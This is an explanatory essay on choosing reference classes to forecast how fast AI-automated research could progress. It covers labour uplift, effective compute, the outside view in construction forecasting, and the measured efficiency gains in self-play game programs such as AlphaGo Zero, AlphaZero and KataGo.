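# Reference Classes for Forecasting the Pace of Automated AI Research

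## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to forecast it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, run and interpret some or all of the research that improves AI. Forecasters care about its pace because an AI system that is good at research can help build a system that is even better at it, creating a feedback loop. Some forecasters expect this loop to compress years of progress into months. Others expect diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power to keep progress from becoming much faster than it is now.

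Fully automated AI research has no track record, so many forecasts rely on the record of something else, such as how fast programs improved at Go or how fast image classifiers became cheaper to train. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that a forecaster can use their record to predict it. Forecasting from that record is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the company, its models and its supply of chips. People disagree a good deal about which past cases are similar enough, but a forecaster first has to say which quantity the record is supposed to predict, because people who speak of AI research going "twice as fast" mean several different things.

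### How AI research proceeds, and what it means to automate it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that someone must monitor for failures. Then they analyse the results, which lead to new ideas. For example, a researcher might suspect that removing duplicate passages from the training text would improve a model. She writes the filter, trains one small model with it and one without, and compares them. If the filter helps, she has to decide whether to repeat the test on a larger model, which costs far more and may give a different result.

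That last decision is hard because computing power ("compute") is scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates three uses of compute in AI research: training models, running experiments, and running the AI systems that act as researchers. Experiments take a large share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, and the other 90% on training that did not directly shape a public product. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that progress requires both ideas and the chips to test them.

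AI can do any share of the work in this pipeline, from suggesting hypotheses to carrying out every stage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that automatable research might not be automated, because regulation or slow adoption could lead companies to keep employing people.

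### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more compute and partly because developers use that compute better. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that makes this better use possible, measured by the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

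Suppose training a model to reach some score on a test takes 9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A year later, with better methods and cleaner data, another model reaches the same score with 3 × 10²⁴, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If the developer also trains its new flagship with four times the original compute, effective compute has grown 3 × 4 = 12-fold. With the old methods, the developer would have needed twelve times the original compute to match the new flagship. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs), the year's growth is 0.48 from algorithms plus 0.60 from compute, or 1.08 in total.

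Progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so "twice as fast" means twice as many orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the pace then doubles, efficiency grows ninefold a year (0.95 OOM), not sixfold.

The definition assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies as a weakness. In one experiment it describes, replacing an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) with a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. So some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few old ideas that save more compute as training runs grow. If this explains most of the progress, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips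 would gain less than the historical rate suggests. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the measured progress may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" something of a misnomer.

### Learning from a score

Several of the records that forecasters borrow come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In self-play, the system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself. A Go program can play millions of games this way against an opponent that improves as fast as it does, and nobody has to supply examples of good play.

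This works because Go has a verifiable reward, meaning a training signal that a program can compute reliably. The rules settle who won. A passed software test and a mathematical proof that a proof checker accepts are verifiable rewards too, and Chan, Winter and colleagues attribute some of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to training on such feedback. (No opponent is necessary, so reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards need not involve self-play.)

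Go is also a closed domain, with fixed rules, an unambiguous score and a simulator that captures everything that matters in a real game. In an open-ended domain, such as choosing a research programme, people must work out the goal, the measure of success or both as they go. AI research includes both kinds of work. An AI agent that rewrites a piece of training code can time the new version and learn almost at once whether it is faster, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a new model architecture is much more expensive to check. The record from Go is therefore a better guide to some research tasks than to others.

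### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

**Labour uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of research staff. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes several readings of this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model). In the one he prefers, uplift is the X at which a company would be equally happy to keep AI or to lose it and have its staff do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Multiplying the headcount by X would be worth much less, because ten people can rarely finish in an hour what one person does in ten hours.

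Counts of output are a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimated what gain the figure might imply. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate would be lower if the code is wordier and higher if AI also helps with other tasks. A survey by METR (2026) similarly distinguishes the gain in speed from the gain in the value of what people produce.

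**Progress speed-up** is the current pace of AI progress divided by a stated earlier pace, but people often leave the earlier pace unstated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the comparison period as the preceding twelve months, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and also requires that AI plausibly account for the doubling. A company could meet one of these standards and miss another. A rolling baseline is especially misleading because if the pace of progress doubles and then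 holds steady for two years, comparing the second year with the first shows no speed-up.

**The date of a milestone** depends on the distance left to cover as well as on the pace. Two common milestones are the Automated Coder, an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering, and top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientific ability in every domain. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper on verifying limits on AI, puts 18 months between them, assuming that compute doubles every six months and that research for a given amount of compute is ten times as fast at the end of the interval as at the start. A different assumption about compute growth would change the date even if AI's contribution stayed the same. In a forecast for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that learning of a true fourfold labour uplift would cut his median wait for the Automated Coder from 4 years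 to about 1.3. By his own conversion, such an uplift makes progress only 1.75 times as fast, which alone would shorten the wait to about 2.3 years. The rest of the reduction comes from concluding that AI is already further along than he had thought.

**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that progress keeps speeding up with human labour and compute held fixed. For example, a company might stop hiring and buying chips while its AI systems continue to improve its algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if each tripling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before. If each takes longer, progress slows, however fast it was when the hiring and buying stopped. The outcome depends largely on the returns to research (r), the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

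Full automation does not guarantee this kind of acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion, but in the models of Cunningham and colleagues it need not, since ideas can get harder to find faster than the machines improve. They also allow for growth spurts. Code that already uses a chip at half of its maximum efficiency can get only twice as good, so an acceleration that depends on such code soon ends. Nor does a large speed-up today imply a self-sustaining one, because the companies are not holding their compute fixed: Kwa puts its growth at threefold a year. ("Intelligence explosion" itself is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan, Winter and colleagues mean years of advances compressed into months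 or less.)

### Why doubling staff output does not double progress

Suppose research effort depends equally on labour L and experiment compute C:

$$E = L^{0.5} \times C^{0.5}$$

Doubling both labour and compute doubles effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies effort by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, because twice as many ideas must share the same chips. Doubling effort through labour alone therefore takes a fourfold labour uplift. Cotra applies the same rule in reverse. If algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as they used to, without extra compute, labour uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine.

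Effort of this kind drives only algorithmic progress. The rest of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so the effect on overall progress is smaller still. Greenblatt's version for Redwood Research gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. A fourfold labour uplift then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.15 and overall progress by about 1.75. The eightfold increase in code, which is equivalent to 2.8 times the labour, would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.8 and overall progress by about 1.5.

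This is why published estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the pace differ so widely. Kwa gets 3.5, counting only the pace of research and development. Greenblatt gets 5.3 with the same exponents because he counts overall progress. He reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about 8, and a statement by Anthropic as implying something like 40, which he doubts. Cotra gets roughly 10 for a company that has already kept up the doubled pace for several months, because the easier discoveries are gone by then.

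The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put the algorithmic gain from a fourfold uplift anywhere between 1.5 and 2.6. The form of the equation is uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general function with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily labour can stand in for compute. At σ = 1 it reduces to the equation above. With equal weights and fixed compute, it gives these multiples of research effort:

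| Labour uplift | σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (good substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for a twofold uplift, but it determines nearly the whole result for a hundredfold uplift, and fully automated research is more like the hundredfold case. The data do not settle the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted 27 company-years from four AI developers and got σ = 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but a value indistinguishable from zero when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because they had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same for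 every company in every year.

A forecaster can therefore test a reference class only against one named quantity, with a stated baseline period and unit. "AI research will take off the way Go did" could refer to labour uplift, speed-up, a date or what happens after a freeze on chips, and almost any outcome would fit one of them. An example of a testable forecast is that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will rise at least twice as many points a year in 2027 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The ECI is a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks.

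## Choosing a reference class and defending the choice

After choosing the quantity to predict, a forecaster looks for past cases to base the prediction on. Psychologists and planners developed this method for more ordinary questions, such as how many copies a book will sell or how far a tram line will exceed its budget. It works reasonably well for those questions, but most of the reasons it does so do not apply to AI.

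### Origins of the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information about the case at hand, such as a novel's author and plot, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, which leads them to underestimate how long projects take (the planning fallacy). For example, a late delivery, a strike or bad weather can each delay a building's opening. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are twenty possible mishaps, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%. A forecaster who looks at how long similar buildings usually take doesn't need to list the mishaps.

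Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually track outcomes (the correlation ρ), and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the correlation ρ is 0.6. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The details of the case therefore count in proportion to how well such details have predicted outcomes before. They narrow the range of plausible outcomes much less than they move the forecast, because the width of the range is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.4, the range is just 8% narrower than the range for the whole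 class.

Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a suggestion that nobody had systematically evaluated. They also thought that some problems had almost no usable class, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found. Redefining the quantity sometimes helps. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products exceeded their budgets are easier to compare than their development costs. AI forecasters do something similar when they convert gains in different fields into orders of magnitude of compute saved.

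The names "inside view" and "outside view" came later. Dan Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman coined them around 1993. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He hadn't thought of those teams when he gave his own, much shorter estimate minutes earlier. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

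### The record in construction

Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a three-step procedure:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for comparison.
2. Establish the probability distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Rail projects in his data cost 45% more than forecast on average and roads 20% more, with no improvement over 70 years. For roads he used 172 completed projects, of which about a fifth overran by more than 32%. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of exceeding the budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate for a road. The same risk requires adding 57% for rail. When consultants applied the rail figure to a planned Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £255 million, they got £400 million, compared with the promoter's £320 million.

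The UK made this kind of adjustment compulsory for major projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large UK transport projects approved after that date and found that costs exceeded the budget by 5% on average. An earlier Treasury-commissioned study of 50 large public projects had found an overrun of 38%. Of the newer UK projects, 62% finished within budget, against a government target of 50%. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a government target of 70%.

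This is fairly good evidence that the method removes bias on average, but weaker evidence that forecasts became precise. A bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same, and the UK results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Park's sample also leaves out cancelled projects, and the earlier study covered a different mix of work.

Most AI comparisons lack two features of the road data. The first is a large sample of completed cases. The road data cover 172 roads, while AI has not yet completely taken over a single research field. The second is a forecast to compare with each outcome, which makes it possible to measure how wrong planners tend to be. A record of how fast Go programs improved contains no forecasts, so it may be informative about Go but can't be used to correct a forecaster's optimism. Flyvbjerg himself acknowledges that the method may miss outcomes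 beyond all precedent, and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies.

### One case belongs to many classes

Even plentiful data would not settle which class to use. Consider a railway tunnel with an estimated cost of £100 million. By Flyvbjerg's figures, a planner who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun should add 40% if the project is classed as rail and 23% if it is classed as a tunnel. The project belongs to both classes, so the budget is either £140 million or £123 million.

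Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Hájek (2007) describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, a single event can be classified in several ways, and its probability may change with the classification. People usually raise this against frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in a class of events, but Hájek argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. His partial solution is to treat probability as always conditional: a project has one probability of an overrun given that it is a rail project and another given that it is a tunnel, and neither is an estimate of some further "true" probability. He concedes that this leaves the practical problem of choosing which probability to act on.

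A common rule is to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that might be railway tunnels, if enough of them exist. But the number of cases falls quickly as a class narrows. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the same trade-off with books: all hardcover novels make a large but very mixed class, while the earlier books of one author are the natural comparison but may be too few to cover what happens next. For automated AI research, the narrowest class is fully automated AI research, which has no members, so every usable class is broader. People can broaden it towards machine learning, software or economic revolutions, and get very different answers.

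### The dispute over AI

The economist Robin Hanson used a much broader reference class in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which treats history as a series of abrupt transitions to faster growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a next phase in which the economy doubles every one to two weeks. Even with the class fixed, the forecast depends on the method of extrapolation. Dividing 15 years by each of the earlier speed-ups (about 150-fold, 270-fold and 57-fold) gives doubling times from three weeks to three months.

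Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single AI to improve itself rapidly, objected both to the class and to the way people were using it. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) lists three classes for an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%. Hanson placed it with farming and industry. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would place it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, a class which suggests that anyone expecting business as usual will be far too conservative. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Each side can answer any forecast with a class that favours the opposite one, and nobody can tell which class was right until the outcome is known.

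Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases like homework. If a student always plans to finish ten days early and always finishes one day early, the next assignment should follow the same pattern. He required that the new case differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, with similar forces at work in each. Farming and self-improving AI are too different to meet this condition. He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

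Hanson replied that he had never treated his growth figures as the end of the discussion. He argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and he wanted to see their track record.

Each has a point. Three transitions are very little evidence for a doubling time measured in weeks, and Yudkowsky's alternative class has only two members. But using a causal model doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to estimate its parameters from past cases. Reference classes can also be useful when they have rivals. Almost every question in a forecasting tournament has several plausible classes, and participants still benefit from using them. Reference class tennis becomes a serious problem when people choose the class after seeing which forecast it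 gives, and when they never say what would count against their choice. According to *The Outside View isn't magic*, disputes over the outside view often end with opponents insisting or denying that some example belongs in the class.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, went further and recommended dropping the phrase. He had noticed people applying it to trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People then trust the other methods because of reference class forecasting's good reputation, even though the original research never tested them. One reviewer answered that the distinction is useful and that people should specify what they mean. Kokotajlo called that sensible but still recommended dropping the phrase.

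He also separates reference classes from analogies, which have smaller samples and looser similarities. By that standard, most comparisons people use for automated AI research are analogies. A single case such as Go supplies a rate but no distribution, so the forecaster can't carry out Flyvbjerg's second step and has to get the range of uncertainty from another source.

Choosing a trend also takes an argument about causes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, considers extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But earlier technology sectors levelled off, and it is unclear what revenue would correspond to AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. The forecasters gave revenue some weight but built their model on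 METR's time horizon, which measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks AI can complete. They considered it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to much more capable systems. Someone who thinks coding ability is a poor guide to research ability will reject that choice, however well the trend fits past data.

### Six tests for a candidate class

A forecaster can at least state the argument in a form that others can check. The class should measure the same output as the forecast. Hanson's series combines brain size, population and economic output, so its members don't all measure the same thing. Go has a similar problem, because programs gain Elo points (a rating based on results against other players), which don't convert at a fixed rate into the compute that a better training method saves.

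A forecaster also needs to know the inputs. If a field doubled its output while tripling its staff, someone who sees only the output will expect too much from a field whose staff stays constant.

The cases in the reference class should have feedback of the same kind as automated AI research, and getting it should take similar resources. Progress that depended on millions of exactly scored games, each needing little compute, may not continue where each trial is a large training run with an ambiguous result.

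People often pick cases because those cases succeeded. Go is a famous case because AI mastered it, but a fair sample would also include tasks that researchers worked on just as hard with little success. Kahneman's curriculum expert avoided this mistake by counting the teams that gave up. If he had left them out, he would have answered "seven to ten years" without mentioning a 40% chance of never finishing.

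The number of independent cases also matters. Ten games that one laboratory mastered with one algorithm are closer to one case than to ten. If the results have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, ten of them give about as much information about the average as 1.2 independent results.

Finally, the record should cover the conditions being forecast. Human researchers produced most of the measured progress in language models, so applying the same rate to research without people extrapolates beyond the data, even though the subject is the same.

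Here is a rough application to four candidates, for a forecast of how fast algorithms will improve once AI does the research:

| Test | Self-play game (Go) | Language-model training | Semiconductors | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | No: playing strength | Yes: compute needed for a given score | Partly: computation per chip or per dollar | No: problems solved |
| Known inputs | Compute often, staff time rarely | Partly: developers keep much of it private | Mostly: long records of spending | Rarely: many failed attempts go unreported |
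| Same feedback | Only for tasks with a quick, exact score | Yes | No: making chips is a slow physical process | Partly: a program can check a proof, but not whether the question was worth asking |
| Not picked for success | No | Partly: developers publicise their best models | No: famous for its long run of growth | Only if someone fixed the list of problems in advance |
| Independent cases | Few: similar methods across games | Few: developers borrow from one another | One industry | Many problems, few AI systems |
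| Range | Far beyond the best humans, within one game | Mostly research led by people | Many orders of magnitude, led by people | Includes problems that people had not solved |

No candidate passes every test, and which failures matter depends on the question. Language-model training is the obvious class for estimating the current pace of algorithmic progress because it is the same activity, but it is a poor guide to what happens when humans no longer do the work. Go covers the transition from below the best humans to far above them, but in a domain where experiments require almost no resources. Semiconductors are useful mainly for estimating how much extra effort a field needs to sustain steady exponential progress for decades. Mathematics may be informative about the parts of research that a program can check.

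### How Epoch AI adjusted for a mismatch

A reference class that fails a test can still be useful if the forecaster can correct for the failure. Epoch AI tried this in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It first estimated how much compute training such a system would take, using a method it calls the Direct Approach. The method extrapolates how language models' prediction errors fall with scale, to the point where a human judge could hardly tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI then projected how soon investment, hardware and algorithms would together supply that much effective compute.

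For algorithms, it started from a measured rate in computer vision of 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in recognising images, so Epoch AI multiplied this rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", m:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} = 0.4 \times m$$

The values for m came from a poll of its own staff. The published specification gives it a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval of about 0.36 to 1.24. So the central guess was that progress would be a third slower than in vision, with some chance that it would be faster. At the median, the rate falls to 0.27 OOM a year, which means that efficiency grows 1.8-fold annually instead of 2.5-fold. Over five years that compounds to a 21-fold gain instead of a 100-fold one. (The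 specification still pairs the multiplier with an older baseline of 0.55 OOM a year, so the multiplier may be out of date as well.)

If algorithms for transformative AI improve at a steady fraction of the rate in vision, the right multiplier, m, fully corrects the forecast. Giving m a distribution also includes our uncertainty about it in the forecast. If the vision rate and m are lognormal and independent, the 80% interval for the final rate runs from about 0.11 to 0.62 OOM a year. Its upper end is 5.5 times its lower end, compared with 3.2 times for vision alone. Because the multiplier is a separate number, a critic can replace it without rebuilding the model. Once researchers have measured progress in language models directly, the ratio of that rate to the measured rate in vision can replace the poll.

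That replacement covers only the transfer from vision to language models. The transfer from research by people to research by AI needs its own multiplier, but no one has measured the rate of fully automated research, which the ratio requires.

A constant multiplier also cannot change the shape of the curve. Suppose progress runs at 0.27 OOM a year for two years and then automation doubles it for three. The five-year total is about 2.1 OOM. Setting m to 1.06 gives the same total, but makes the forecast much too fast before automation and too slow afterwards. It would miss the acceleration, which is what people most want to predict. Epoch AI included a separate limit on total algorithmic gains, with a median of about 5 OOM, but this only slows progress as the limit approaches, and its values also came from a poll. Epoch AI contrasts its extrapolation with more sophisticated models that represent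 the economic processes behind the trends.

The multiplier also adds no evidence. If people picked vision because it had improved unusually fast, a multiplier below one would offset the bias only if the staff knew roughly how large the bias was. The procedure also reverses the order that Kahneman and Tversky recommended, which was to start with an intuitive estimate and move it towards the class average. Epoch AI started with the class rate and moved away from it by intuition. Applying Kahneman and Tversky's correction with ρ at 0.5 would move the median rate from 0.27 back up to 0.33 OOM a year. To choose ρ properly, a forecaster would need a record of earlier guesses about how rates transfer between domains, scored against what happened.

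## Measuring the rate of progress in self-play games

Go is the best-known case of AI overtaking people quickly. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. By October 2017 DeepMind had a successor that learned Go without seeing any human games, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. This successor trained for only three days, but that is the time one program took to learn with a finished method. Researchers took far longer to improve the methods, and a forecast of AI research needs to keep these two rates apart.

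### How AlphaGo and its successors learn

DeepMind trained two neural networks for the original AlphaGo. It first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved that network through reinforcement learning. It then trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position, using games that the policy network had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the more promising continuations.

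AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and merged the two networks into one. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), it starts with random play and repeats a loop:

1. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move (**p**) and an estimate of who will win (v).
2. The tree search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates this position, and the search updates its averages for the moves that led there.
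3. The number of times the search visited each move gives a new set of probabilities (**π**), which usually favours much stronger moves than **p** does. The program picks its move from **π**.
4. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner (z, which is +1 or −1).
5. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games.

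Step 5 minimises this quantity, in which the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The loop works because the network with search plays better than the network alone, so the search can always supply a better example to imitate. The gap is large. In DeepMind's final tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. (A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.)

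AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months.

AlphaZero applied almost the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues allowed for draws and removed features that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. They also updated one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program in under two. But it needed a separate network for each game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play*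 (2026), a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Only the learning method, which people had designed, carried over between games.

### Learning within a run and improving the method

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how self-play programs improve when the method stays the same. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random play and perfect play, the best networks gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. With algorithmic efficiency A added to the formula (Jones kept it fixed), playing strength is roughly:

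$$\text{Elo} = 500 \times \log_{10}(A \times C) + \text{constant}$$

Algorithmic progress is a rise in A. During a training run, C rises as the program uses more compute, while A stays the same. A hundredfold increase in C adds 1,000 Elo without any algorithmic progress.

How fast a program improves within a run depends heavily on how many chips it uses. AlphaZero took eight hours to overtake the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but it was generating games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips at once. On a single chip, those games would have taken about four and a half years. The same applies to OpenAI Five, which learned the five-a-side video game Dota 2 by self-play. OpenAI reported that the version that played the world champions in April 2019 won 99.9% of its games against the version from the previous August. Between the two versions, its total experience grew from 10,000 to 45,000 years of play,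 mainly because OpenAI kept training it.

The second rate, the growth of A, is the relevant one for forecasting the pace of automated AI research, because raising A is a large part of what AI researchers do. AlphaGo Zero never raised A. Training constantly changed its network's weights, but the search procedure, the network's architecture and the formula that training minimised stayed as DeepMind had set them until people replaced them with better ones. So the growth of A in games measures human research too, and can serve only as a baseline for what automation might speed up.

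The first rate instead helps estimate how quickly an AI system could master a particular research skill once someone has built a way to practise and score it. Suppose a company wants a model to get better at speeding up training code and can time the result of every attempt. Judging by AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours, the model might pass quickly through human level to a much higher one. But that would take a great deal of cheap practice, and mastering one such task would not in itself improve how the model learns.

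### How fast researchers have reduced the cost

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the most direct measurement of the second rate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an OpenAI paper that compared the compute older and newer systems needed for the same performance. They estimated that AlphaZero's whole Go run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which reduces the compute needed by another factor of 1.8. Together, these give an 8-fold reduction in about a year, or 0.9 OOM a year.

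Their other example from games is OpenAI Five. After the match against the world champions, OpenAI trained a second system from scratch, called Rerun, using the final version of the code and the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took 770 petaflop/s-days for the original and 150 for Rerun, a fivefold reduction. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original, so matching the original's strength may have taken even less compute.

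However, better algorithms don't explain all of the fivefold saving. The original had to keep learning while the game's publisher changed the rules and OpenAI changed the network. More than twenty times in ten months, OpenAI used a technique it called surgery to transfer the trained network into an altered design. Rerun avoided all of this, so some of the saving came from training after development rather than during it.

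*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a larger reduction in training compute. Wu's open-source program KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF OpenGo used. To make the comparison less dependent on hardware, he also estimated how many times each program ran its network during self-play, weighted by the network's size, and again got a factor of about 50. He estimated at least a tenfold reduction relative to Leela Zero, a project that trained on volunteers' computers.

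Wu then removed his techniques one at a time in shorter, two-day runs. Leaving one out made training take 1.25 to 1.65 times as long, and multiplying the six factors gives 9.1. Techniques that could work in other games contribute a factor of about 3.6, and those specific to Go a factor of about 2.6. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, but some of the gap between 9.1 and 50 probably comes from differences in engineering. For forecasting algorithmic progress, 50 is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

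This is hard to turn into an annual rate because ELF OpenGo reproduced an earlier method. One option is to count the 14 months from the first AlphaZero paper in December 2017 to the first version of Wu's paper in February 2019. That gives 1.5 OOM a year for a fiftyfold saving and 0.8 for a ninefold one.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) covers many more research groups but measures a different quantity, the amount of experience an algorithm needs to reach a given score. It uses Atari video games and simulated robots, which don't involve self-play. Dorner took the data from published learning curves and fitted an exponential to the best result at each date. The experience needed on Atari halved every 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots it halved every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm received exact data about the robot's position, and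 every 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images.

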